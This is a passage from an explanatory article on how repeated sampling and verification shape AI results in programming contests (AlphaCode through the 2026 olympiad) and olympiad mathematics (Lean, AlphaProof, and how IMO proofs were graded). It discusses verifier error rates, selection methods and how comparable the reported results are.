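Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, this curve and p determine the accuracy of two common methods. Rejection sampling draws answers until one scores above the threshold. Best-of-N draws N answers and submits the one with the highest score. If the curve has the usual bowed shape, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. With unlimited samples, both methods reach the same accuracy.

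That limit depends only on p and on the strict end of the curve, where f approaches zero. If m is the slope there, meaning the ratio of t to f among the very highest scores, then

limit = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

For a model with p = 0.01, a slope of 50 again gives a limit of 34%, and raising the limit to 90% takes a slope of about 890. But if some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, the limit is 100%, however badly the verifier scores the rest.

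Results with a few samples depend mostly on the lenient end of the curve and give little information about the strict end. In one of the experiments, on a single school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracy diverged with more. Dorner and colleagues proved that, in general, results with a few samples are compatible with an eventual accuracy of either zero or 100%.

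This is a worst case, and measuring the verifier's errors directly improves forecasts. Iyengar used 32 labelled attempts per problem to estimate both p and the error rates, then predicted success at up to 8,192 attempts. With simulated verifiers, the average forecast error was 1.9 percentage points, against 7.6 for extending the early success curve as a power law. On programming contest problems with real tests, the advantage was smaller, 2.1 points against 2.8. For best-of-N selection by score, extending the curve did better.

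The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar analysed an AI agent that repaired real software bugs, with a language model scoring its repairs. With one attempt per bug, requiring a score of at least 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the scorer rejected some good repairs and there was no second attempt. A lenient threshold worked better with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. These figures count a bug left without a repair and a bad repair equally as failures, so a user who would rather have no repair than a bad one might still want the filter with a single attempt.

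### Selecting without an oracle

Majority voting needs no verifier, but more samples help only where the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10%, voting will be right every time given enough samples. But if the right answer comes up 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40%, voting will eventually always pick the wrong one, which is worse than taking a single attempt. Across a benchmark, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right. In the MATH experiment by Brown and colleagues, accuracy had almost reached that level by 100 samples. Voting also works only when different attempts can produce the same answer, which rules out most essays and long programs.

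Ranking by a scoring model can pick out a right answer that came up only once. Its accuracy stops improving at a limit set by the highest-scored answers, and that limit varies widely between subjects. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose among 4 to 64 answers to each MATH problem, 86% to 93% of the chosen answers were right, against about 81% with language models as judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method got about 43%, less than a single call to one judge.

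Most scoring models evaluate each answer separately, so they ignore the agreement between answers that voting relies on. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a scorer that evaluates all the candidates together. On hard mathematics problems, it chose among 64 answers up to 6% more accurately than strong alternatives.

A verifier can also score unfinished solutions, so that the system spends its effort on the promising ones. If the verifier wrongly discards every partial solution that could have led to the right answer, the search cannot recover. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested such searches with two small models. On school mathematics problems, a search guided by step-by-step scores beat plain sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each produced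 one complete solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH it trailed by nearly 30 points.

When searches were guided by the other type of verifier, which predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer, 77% to 89% of failures came from discarding good partial solutions. The shortfall was worse on harder problems, the ones such searches are supposed to help with. However, Yu and colleagues measured coverage, so a user of plain sampling would still have had to pick the right answer out of the samples.

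Self-verification, in which a model checks its own answers, has given the most encouraging results. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro randomly sample many answers and check each one. Accuracy kept rising as they scaled this up, and the model overtook OpenAI's o1-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, on popular benchmarks. The researchers attribute part of the gain to "implicit scaling", in which a larger pool of answers makes the checking more accurate. Comparing answers also helped, because differences between them point to likely errors, and so did rewriting answers in a form that is easier to check.

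The same models were very weak at checking answers when simply asked to, so the gains depended on how the researchers set up the checking. Performance kept improving over the range they tested, but the results don't show where the improvement would stop.

### How fixed the ceiling is

The ceiling on precision is mathematically certain only for a fixed model with a fixed verifier, and people can change both. If more samples make checking more accurate, as Zhao and colleagues found, then f falls and the ceiling rises as the number of attempts grows.

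Adding a second test can raise the precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose the model has p = 0.01 and its programs must pass two tests, each of which accepts 2% of wrong programs. If the tests' errors are independent, only 0.04% of wrong programs pass both, and the precision rises from 34% to 96%. If half of the wrong programs that pass the first test also pass the second, the precision rises only to 50%.

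Language models acting as judges often make strongly correlated errors. Iyengar examined about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one call to a judge with the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges led to the acceptance of 5% more of the wrong answers and 3% more of the right ones, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised acceptance of right ones, which increased final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. A majority of judges raises the ceiling on accuracy only if it lowers the ratio of f, the share of wrong answers accepted, to t, the share of right answers accepted. This ratio has to be measured for each kind of task.

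Better tests are a more dependable remedy where people can write them. The limits Stroebl and colleagues found apply to verifiers with about ten tests per exercise. A system that used the HumanEval+ tests as its verifier would reject the programs that counted as false positives in their study, though it might still accept incorrect programs that the fuller tests miss. In ordinary software work nobody gives the system 764 good tests, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how their results would change if a model wrote the tests itself. Model-written tests could also reject correct programs, which the human-written tests in their experiment did not do.

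A better model raises p, but f may change too, so a calculation that keeps the old f can overstate the gain in precision. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 with f at 0.02 would lift precision from 34% to 98%. If f also rose to 0.31, its value for GPT-4o on HumanEval, precision would be 76%. Iyengar therefore recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes.

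## Competitive programming from AlphaCode to the 2026 olympiad

Programming contests have the thorough tests that HumanEval lacked. Contestants get a few hours to write programs for a handful of problems, and an automatic judge runs each submission on a large set of hidden tests, which include awkward inputs and catch programs that are too slow. Contestants can run their programs freely on the one or two example tests printed with each problem, but contests limit the number of submissions or penalize wrong ones. An AI system that has written thousands of programs therefore has to select a few to submit.

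### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first AI system to compete with people in programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes a language model trained on public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To vary the programs, the researchers put a random difficulty rating and random topic labels in the prompts.

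The system then ran every program on the example tests and threw out those that failed. This removed more than 99% of them but could still leave thousands. On roughly one problem in ten, no program survived. A second model wrote additional test inputs. The correct outputs for these were unknown, but the system could still group together programs that gave identical outputs. It submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to a maximum of ten, which is in effect a majority vote on what programs do. Li and colleagues suggest that the largest groups were the most likely to be correct because right programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

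Li and colleagues defined **n@k** because pass@k doesn't describe a system that writes a million programs and submits ten. This measure is the share of problems solved when a system writes k programs and submits at most n of them. The system can choose its submissions using only what a contestant would know, so it can't use the hidden tests. Pass@k is the special case k@k, where the system submits every program, so it is the upper limit for any method of selection.

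AlphaCode's best-known result is a 10@1,000,000 score of 34.2% on 117 held-out problems, which the researchers also used to compare versions of the system. With 1,000 programs per problem the score was 21.0%, so generating a thousand times as many programs added 13 percentage points. On a separate set of 165 later problems, the system solved 29.6% with 100,000 programs per problem. The tests in both sets were weaker than a real judge's and accepted some slow or wrong programs.

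Selection was essential, because when the researchers submitted ten unfiltered programs at random, the solve rate stayed flat however many programs the model wrote. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate remained well below pass@k, so the pool often contained a correct program that the system did not submit.

Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode's programs in ten simulated contests on Codeforces, a competition site, using the site's own judge. Each contest had more than 5,000 participants. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average and averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Without the cap of ten submissions, its average rank improved only to the top 48.8%, while submissions per solved problem rose to 28.8.

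AlphaCode 2 kept the same design but used a much better model, Gemini Pro, and added a scoring model to choose the best program in each of the ten largest groups. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023), it solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems with a million programs and ten submissions per problem, compared with 25% for the original, and did better than an estimated 85% of contestants. It needed only about 100 programs per problem to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Google DeepMind still considered it too costly to operate at scale.

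### Four scores from the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for high-school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and each problem has several subtasks, some much easier than the full problem. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts, even if the results come from different programs. A wrong submission carries no penalty beyond using up one of the 50.

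When an accurate judge accepts only a limited number of submissions, choosing which programs to submit is very valuable. Suppose one program in 1,000 is correct. Fifty random submissions will include a correct one only about 5% of the time, whereas 10,000 almost always will. Now suppose a filter removes 95% of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. About 2% of the remaining programs are correct, and 50 random submissions from those will include a correct one 63% of the time.

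OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a system the company entered in the 2024 olympiad under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. The model, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, though the paper elsewhere gives the figure as 10,000 per problem. The system grouped the programs by their outputs on 256 generated inputs, then ranked the groups using the example tests, the generated tests and a learned scoring model. The developers had tuned the weights in this ranking on problems from earlier olympiads.

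The system also used the judge's scores to filter later candidates. Once a program had earned full marks on an easy subtask, the system had the correct outputs for that subtask's inputs and could drop any candidate for a harder subtask that gave different outputs on them.

OpenAI later ran its newer model o3 on the same problems, having checked that they were not in its training data. The two systems produced four scores:

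| System | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 chosen by the selection method | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000, with no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 chosen from 1,024 | 395.64 |

Only the 213 is a live contest result, and it put o1-ioi in the 49th percentile. Without the selection method, the same candidate programs would have averaged 156, so selection added 57 points. The 362.14 is close to a pass@k score with partial credit. It shows that the model had written programs good enough for a gold medal (the threshold was about 360), but the system could not identify them. No contestant could get a score this way, because it takes 200 times the permitted number of submissions. Quoting the 362.14 as evidence that o1-ioi performed at gold-medal level therefore assumes a verifier that the contest rules do not provide.

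o3 reached gold within the rules on submissions, though after the event. The selection method was also far cruder, since OpenAI submitted the 50 programs on which the model had spent the most computation. This worked partly because o3 did some of its own checking. When a problem had a fast but intricate solution, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, and compared the two on small inputs. A single attempt could therefore include several rounds of generate-and-test.

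OpenAI's results for an early version of o3 on 102 Codeforces problems show how much sampling still contributed. The model wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and the paper lists how many were right. Averaging over the problems gives:

| Programs submitted per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One at random | 45% |
| Ten at random | 61% |
| Ten chosen by a scoring model | 72% |
| All 1,162 | 77% |

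On 46 of the 73 problems the system solved with ten chosen submissions, more than half of the programs were correct, so how the ten were chosen hardly mattered. But on 11, fewer than one program in 20 was correct. On one problem, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random submissions would have had a 5% chance of including one of them, but the scoring model ranked one first. Repeated sampling had become unnecessary for most of the problems o3 could solve, but it still determined the result on the hard ones.

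### GenCluster at the 2025 olympiad

OpenAI did not release the models behind these results, so other researchers could not repeat them. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, built a system at Nvidia around gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. They ran it on the 2025 olympiad's problems after the contest and kept to the limit of 50 submissions. The system, GenCluster, works through each of the 39 subtasks as follows:

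1. The model writes 5,000 programs for the subtask, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The model writes 100 programs that produce test inputs and another 100 that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The system keeps an input if at least 75% of the checkers approve it, and continues until it has 100.
3. The system runs every candidate on the 100 inputs and groups together those with identical outputs.
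4. The candidate with the longest reasoning represents its group in a tournament. Each group plays ten matches against random opponents. In each match the model reads both programs and picks the one it judges better. The number of wins decides the ranking.
5. The system submits programs from the top-ranked groups in turn, beginning with the last and usually hardest subtask. When a subtask has full marks, it moves on to the next.

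GenCluster scored 446.75, just above the gold threshold of 438.3. Fifty random submissions from the same pool scored 300.10. Ranking the groups by size, as AlphaCode had done after removing programs that failed the example tests, scored 299.87, no better than random selection. Samadi and colleagues explain that the model rarely wrote correct programs for such hard problems, so the largest groups were usually wrong. The tournament did much better because it could rank a rare program highly based on its code and reasoning. In 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best available program was in one of the 50 top-ranked groups.

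The tournament is an imperfect verifier, but its errors did less harm than those described in the previous section, because a wrong program that won its matches used up one submission and was then rejected by the judge.

Generating more candidates also raised the score. With only 50 programs per subtask, the same procedure scored 332.27. The full run used about 7.3 billion tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, to generate the programs, and about as many again for the tournament. The gold medal came from a single run that scored only eight points above the threshold, and the researchers compared several versions of the ranking method on the same six problems.

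OpenAI's own entry that year scored 533.29 under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), five of the 330 human contestants scored higher, and OpenAI had not trained a model specifically for the event. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method or how much computation it used.

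### Beating the best contestant in 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Tashkent in August, with 375 contestants (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). Nvidia's researchers ran a new system during the contest, before the problems became public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The system had the same time as the contestants, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem and no internet access. The olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

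The method, GenCorrect, uses the judge's scores to guide later attempts. In each round the model writes 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible from one another. The judge scores each subtask. In the next round the system gives the model the best scores so far and several of the earlier programs, and the model picks a subtask that still lacks full marks and tries to improve on it. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. For the live contest, the researchers enlarged the last round to 1,000 programs, which brought the total to 1,800 per problem, and chose the last ten submissions by running all 1,000 programs on generated tests.

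The formula for independent attempts no longer applies, because later attempts depend on earlier results. On the 2025 problems, one version of the model averaged 343.9 points after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. Submitting 200 independent programs per problem, ignoring the submission limit, would have scored 505. With feedback from the judge, 50 submissions therefore scored about as many points as 200 without it, although the five rounds required more programs in total.

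The researchers also accepted worse individual attempts in order to make more of them, a sensible trade for a system with a judge and a fixed time limit. Compressing the model made it run 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score on the 2025 olympiad, with one program per problem, from 59.4% to 52.8% of the points.

The live run had up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 graphics processors. Ficek and colleagues say the result compares systems under the same time and submission limits and is not an equal-resource comparison with people. They later repeated the contest five times with the standard method, which writes 200 programs in every round. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.72. All five were far above the gold threshold, but at least one was slightly below the best contestant's score. The live score is within this range, so that single run can't show whether the enlarged last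 round helped.

### ICPC and AtCoder

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is stricter about wrong answers. University teams get five hours to solve 12 problems, only complete solutions count, and each wrong submission on a problem the team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its time. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said the system's first submission was right on 11 problems and its ninth was right on the hardest (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidate solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access.

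The system therefore made only 20 submissions to the judge during the contest. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, so those successes can't be the result of flooding the judge with guesses. But the submission count doesn't show how many candidates the two models had written beforehand. Rohaninejad said there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", which rules out software built specially for the contest but not a large number of samples.

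Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the same 12 problems, including one that no university team solved. In *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, Lin and Cheng (2025) explain that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then improved their work based on all the attempts. Lin and Cheng do not say how many agents or how much computation the system used. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the system.

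In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an invitational contest in Japan that OpenAI sponsored. In the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions, it solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). After two hours, it had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness (surrounding software) to increase the computation spent on each problem. OpenAI did not say how many attempts the system made or how much computation it used.

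In the other division, heuristics, programs compete for the highest score on an open-ended task with no single correct answer. OpenAI's system came second in 2025. In 2026 the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, but the system won by a wide margin, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Przemysław Dębiak, the human winner in 2025, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. Generate-and-test suits such a task well if a program can measure its own score, because the score then shows whether each change was an improvement.

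### How much still depends on sampling

The number of programs needed for a given result has fallen steeply. AlphaCode 2 matched AlphaCode's result with about 100 programs instead of a million, and o3 with 50 submissions beat o1-ioi with 10,000. Nvidia's winning system wrote 1,800 programs per problem, about 1/550 of AlphaCode's maximum.

The amount of generated text has fallen much less than the number of attempts, because each attempt is now far longer. AlphaCode's programs were limited to 768 tokens each, so a million of them contained at most 768 million tokens. The Nvidia model's attempts on the 2025 problems averaged about 84,000 tokens, including reasoning. At that length, 1,800 attempts contain about 150 million tokens, roughly a fifth of AlphaCode's maximum. Much of the trial and error that once happened between attempts now happens within them, so a low sample count no longer means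 that a system did little searching.

Repeated attempts also still raise scores a great deal. Ficek and colleagues tested ten models, two of their own and eight others with public weights, on the 2025 olympiad with one program per problem. The best, GLM-5.2, earned 66% of the points, short of the 73% needed for gold. One of Nvidia's models went from 304 points with a single program to 502 with GenCorrect. People do not win gold medals with one submission per problem either, so the single-program score is a stricter standard than any contestant faces, but it is the better guide to how a model would do for a programmer who has no judge.

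Outsiders can't make this comparison for the strongest systems. OpenAI didn't publish the number of candidates or the amount of computation behind its entries at the 2025 olympiad, the ICPC and AtCoder, and Google didn't for its ICPC entry. OpenAI's system solved 11 ICPC problems on the first submission, which is good evidence that it could choose well without the judge's help. The hours of failed attempts at AtCoder suggest that its hardest successes still took a long search. Neither result shows how often a single attempt by the underlying model would have been right.

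## Olympiad proofs checked by software and proofs graded by people

A contest judge can test a program by running it, but someone has to read an English proof to decide whether each step follows. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students, contestants write full proofs for six problems and markers award up to seven points for each. An AI system can also write its proofs in English, or in a formal language that software checks. Both approaches have reached gold-medal scores. The reliability of the result depends on the marking if the proofs are in English, and on whether someone translated the problem correctly into the formal language if they are checked by software.

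### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. Both the statement of a theorem and its proof are pieces of code. Here is a two-line example, adapted from a talk by de Moura (2026), *Lean*:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
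```

The first line defines n as odd if there is a natural number k for which n = 2k + 1. The second line states that 3 is odd and proves it by setting k = 1 and having Lean check the arithmetic. De Moura's version uses k = 2, which would give 5 instead of 3, and Lean immediately rejects the proof.

Longer proofs would be tedious to write in this detail, so people use tactics, small programs that fill in one or more steps. A tactic can have bugs, and so can an AI model that chooses tactics, but neither can get a false proof accepted. The result must be a complete proof in Lean's basic language, which a small program called the kernel checks in full. Users need to trust only the kernel. Lean has several independently written kernels, so users can check the same proof with another one.

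Lean is therefore very close to an oracle verifier. The share of wrong candidates it accepts, f in the earlier formula, is practically zero.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement as written. If someone mistakenly defined an odd number as n = 2 * k, Lean would accept a proof that 4 is odd. Similarly, a formal version of an olympiad problem might leave out the condition that a number must be positive, which might make the problem trivial or impossible. Lean cannot detect this error because it isn't given the English version. A person has to compare the two versions, though reading a statement of a few lines takes much less work than reading the proof.

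### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took part in the first medal-level AI result at an IMO, in 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, published the details in *Nature* more than a year later. The system works in a loop:

1. It starts from a Lean statement of the problem, which is the goal.
2. A neural network reads the goal, proposes several tactics and estimates how hard the goal is to prove.
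3. Lean tries each tactic and rejects those that fail. A tactic that works changes the goal or splits it into smaller goals, all of which need proofs.
4. The search continues from the most promising position, and can return to any earlier one, until no goals remain or time runs out.
5. The network trains on the results, so that useful tactics become more likely on later problems.

Lean checks every step here, so the system discards an invalid step before building on it. The network's estimates of difficulty cannot make a wrong proof pass, but they can still steer the search away from a good path, much like the fallible verifiers that Yu and colleagues tested.

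Training needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from English into 80 million formal statements, with several versions of many problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove them, using about 80,000 TPU-days, the equivalent of running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. The translator had a pass@1 of only 60%, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. At the olympiad, a mistranslation could have led to a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so experts translated the problems by hand.

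Four of the five problems that AlphaProof attempted in 2024 required an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. A Lean statement has to include the answer, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidates. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. The candidates included the right answer every time.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. Each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

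During those days AlphaProof searched for proofs and also generated variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and trained on them, using Lean to check its proofs. Counting attempts makes little sense for such a system, so Hubert and colleagues reported the amount of computation instead. The table shows the share of problems solved in two test sets: past IMO problems without geometry, and problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest.

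| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

From the first row to the last, computation grows 360,000-fold and the IMO solve rate rises by 25 percentage points, or about 4.5 points for each tenfold increase. Repeated sampling shows similar diminishing returns. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the past number theory problems but only a fifth of those in combinatorics. A search this long is safe only with a verifier like Lean, because a system given 500 chip-days would probably find any gaps in a weaker verifier.

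### Four attempts at the 2025 olympiad

Four AI systems made well-known attempts at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted proofs in English, while Harmonic and ByteDance used Lean. De Moura lists the medal levels of the two Lean systems.

| System | Language of the proofs | Result | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | English | 35 of 42 points, gold | IMO coordinators |
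| Experimental model (OpenAI) | English | 35 of 42 points, gold | Three former IMO medallists |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean | Gold | Lean |
| Seed Prover (ByteDance) | Lean | Silver | Lean |

OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a statement Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The three medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Google's model also kept to the time limit and worked in English, The Express Tribune reported. The year before, Google had needed experts to translate the problems and days of computation.

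Google DeepMind (2025) described its results as "officially graded and certified" by IMO coordinators under the same criteria as the students' work. In a statement carried by Dawn (2025), IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed the 35 points and praised the clarity of the proofs. But *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account of the event, objects to the phrase "officially graded", arguing that asking a few individual coordinators to check some solutions is very different from grading through channels that all the responsible officials have endorsed. The dispute concerns the status of the grading and casts little doubt on the proofs, which both companies published.

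The number of attempts is harder to establish. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including the amount of computation they used. The article adds that models often use best-of-N selection, as if several students worked separately and handed in only their strongest paper.

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who won IMO gold as a child, argued on Mastodon in July 2025 that results obtained under different formats are not comparable, and that a result means little unless the testers disclose their method, preferably in advance. He imagined a national team whose leader gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the problems in a more convenient form and lets the students work together. The leader then submits only the best of the six solutions, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough.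 Students who would not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way.

Parts of the comparison closely fit AlphaProof, which had days to work and experts who rewrote the problems. The quiet withdrawal also matters because it creates selection among companies. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of a gold-medal score and only the winners announced their results, the public would hear of at least one gold 65% of the time and never learn of the failures. Nothing suggests that Google or OpenAI got lucky in this way, and their later results make it unlikely, but the 2025 scores alone could not rule it out.

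With Lean, readers don't have to trust the markers, but most of Tao's other questions remain open. A checked proof is correct however many attempts came before it, but how much it shows about a system's ability still depends on the time and computation used and any help with translation into Lean. Lean's check is all-or-nothing, so only human markers can give partial credit for an incomplete proof.

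### From failing marks to perfect scores

In early 2025, models did badly when experts graded their proofs without any prior selection or checking. The MathArena group, which tests models on new contest problems before they can appear in training data, had experts mark models' proofs for that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). *MathArena* (2025) reports that even the best models scored below 25%. Some of the same models did very well on contests that ask only for a final answer, where a lucky guess or a faulty argument can still score full marks.

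On the 2025 IMO, the publicly available models that MathArena tested scored below 40%. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that the best of these models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved a problem of medium difficulty when the best of four attempts counted. Epoch AI argued that earlier models already had much of what they needed to win gold, and that the gold medals realised this potential. This resembles the argument that training mostly makes a model reliably produce what it could already produce occasionally.

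OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. Three models, including GPT-5.4, graded the solutions. If their scores for a solution were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, people decided the score. Human checking changed the scores of only three solutions, by two points at most.

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, several AI systems got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants managed. They did not all have the same graders:

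- Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), two Chinese companies, each announced 42 points out of 42. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions, that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that the rules set a deadline and banned human intervention, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Its model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in its family, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.
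- Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 itself. Three AI models graded the solutions and human experts marked a quarter of them. The score was again 42.
- Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. GMA Network's report does not name a grader.

Anthropic's test gives the most information about repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem without tools or any surrounding software. A solution counted as correct only if all three grading models accepted it, and they accepted all 24. The human experts then marked the one solution per problem that Anthropic had specified beforehand, and gave all six full marks.

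This is a pass^4 of 100%, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best attempt. A model that succeeded on 88% of attempts would get 24 out of 24 only about 5% of the time, so the true rate for problems like these is probably above 88%. The result has two small qualifications. One solution came from a rerun at a lower effort setting, because the model had used up its output limit. No person marked 18 of the solutions, so the evidence for those is only as good as the grading models, two of which were also Claude models.

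Research-level proofs were harder for AI systems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the best model scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of previously unseen problems. Perfect marks at the IMO a month later don't show that an AI system's proofs can be trusted on research-level problems, where there is no marking scheme and few people are qualified to read the work.

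### Automatic graders of English proofs

Expert readers are expensive, so researchers have trained models to replace them. To train one, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, needed thousands of proofs labelled right or wrong. They had several models write proofs, collected five verdicts on each proof from three models, and kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed. People checked samples from each type of proof, and the researchers discarded any type on which people and models disagreed too often. In the remaining types, the labels matched human judgement 94.3% of the time. This took people less than 100 hours, whereas labelling all 20,904 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

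The largest ProofVerifier model judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly. The model it was built from scored 72.5%, and GPT-5-mini scored 74.6%. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%, because 141 of the 238 were correct. Yang and colleagues also found that graders tend to be too lenient early in training, since approving a proof takes a few lines while rejecting one requires finding the flaw.

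As with HumanEval's tests, the grader's precision depends on how often the model's proofs are correct. Suppose the grader is right 82.4% of the time on correct and incorrect proofs alike. If 95% of the model's proofs are correct, about 99% of those the grader accepts will be correct. If only 1% are correct, as might happen on a very hard problem, fewer than 5% of those it accepts will be correct. An automatic grader this accurate is adequate for marking a strong model on a familiar contest, but it can't pick out a rare success from an enormous number of failures, as Lean did for AlphaProof.

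Graders of this kind can still help a model choose among its own proofs, as Yang and colleagues found with theirs. The models in their comparison are also well behind the strongest ones. On another set of human-labelled proofs, OpenAI's older o3 judged 83.1% correctly without special training, compared with 75.7% for the smallest ProofVerifier.

### AI translates long proofs into Lean

Mathematicians used to have to choose between writing a proof quickly in English and writing it in a language like Lean so that software could check it. Translating a long proof into a formal language took years. For the Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups, the work took 15 people six years, according to the Chinese science news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026).

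The proof of the full classification of finite simple groups is far longer, at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof shows that mathematicians have found every one of them. In a November 2024 chat (Lean community, 2024), a participant thought it would be hopeless to get people to formalise the proof, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

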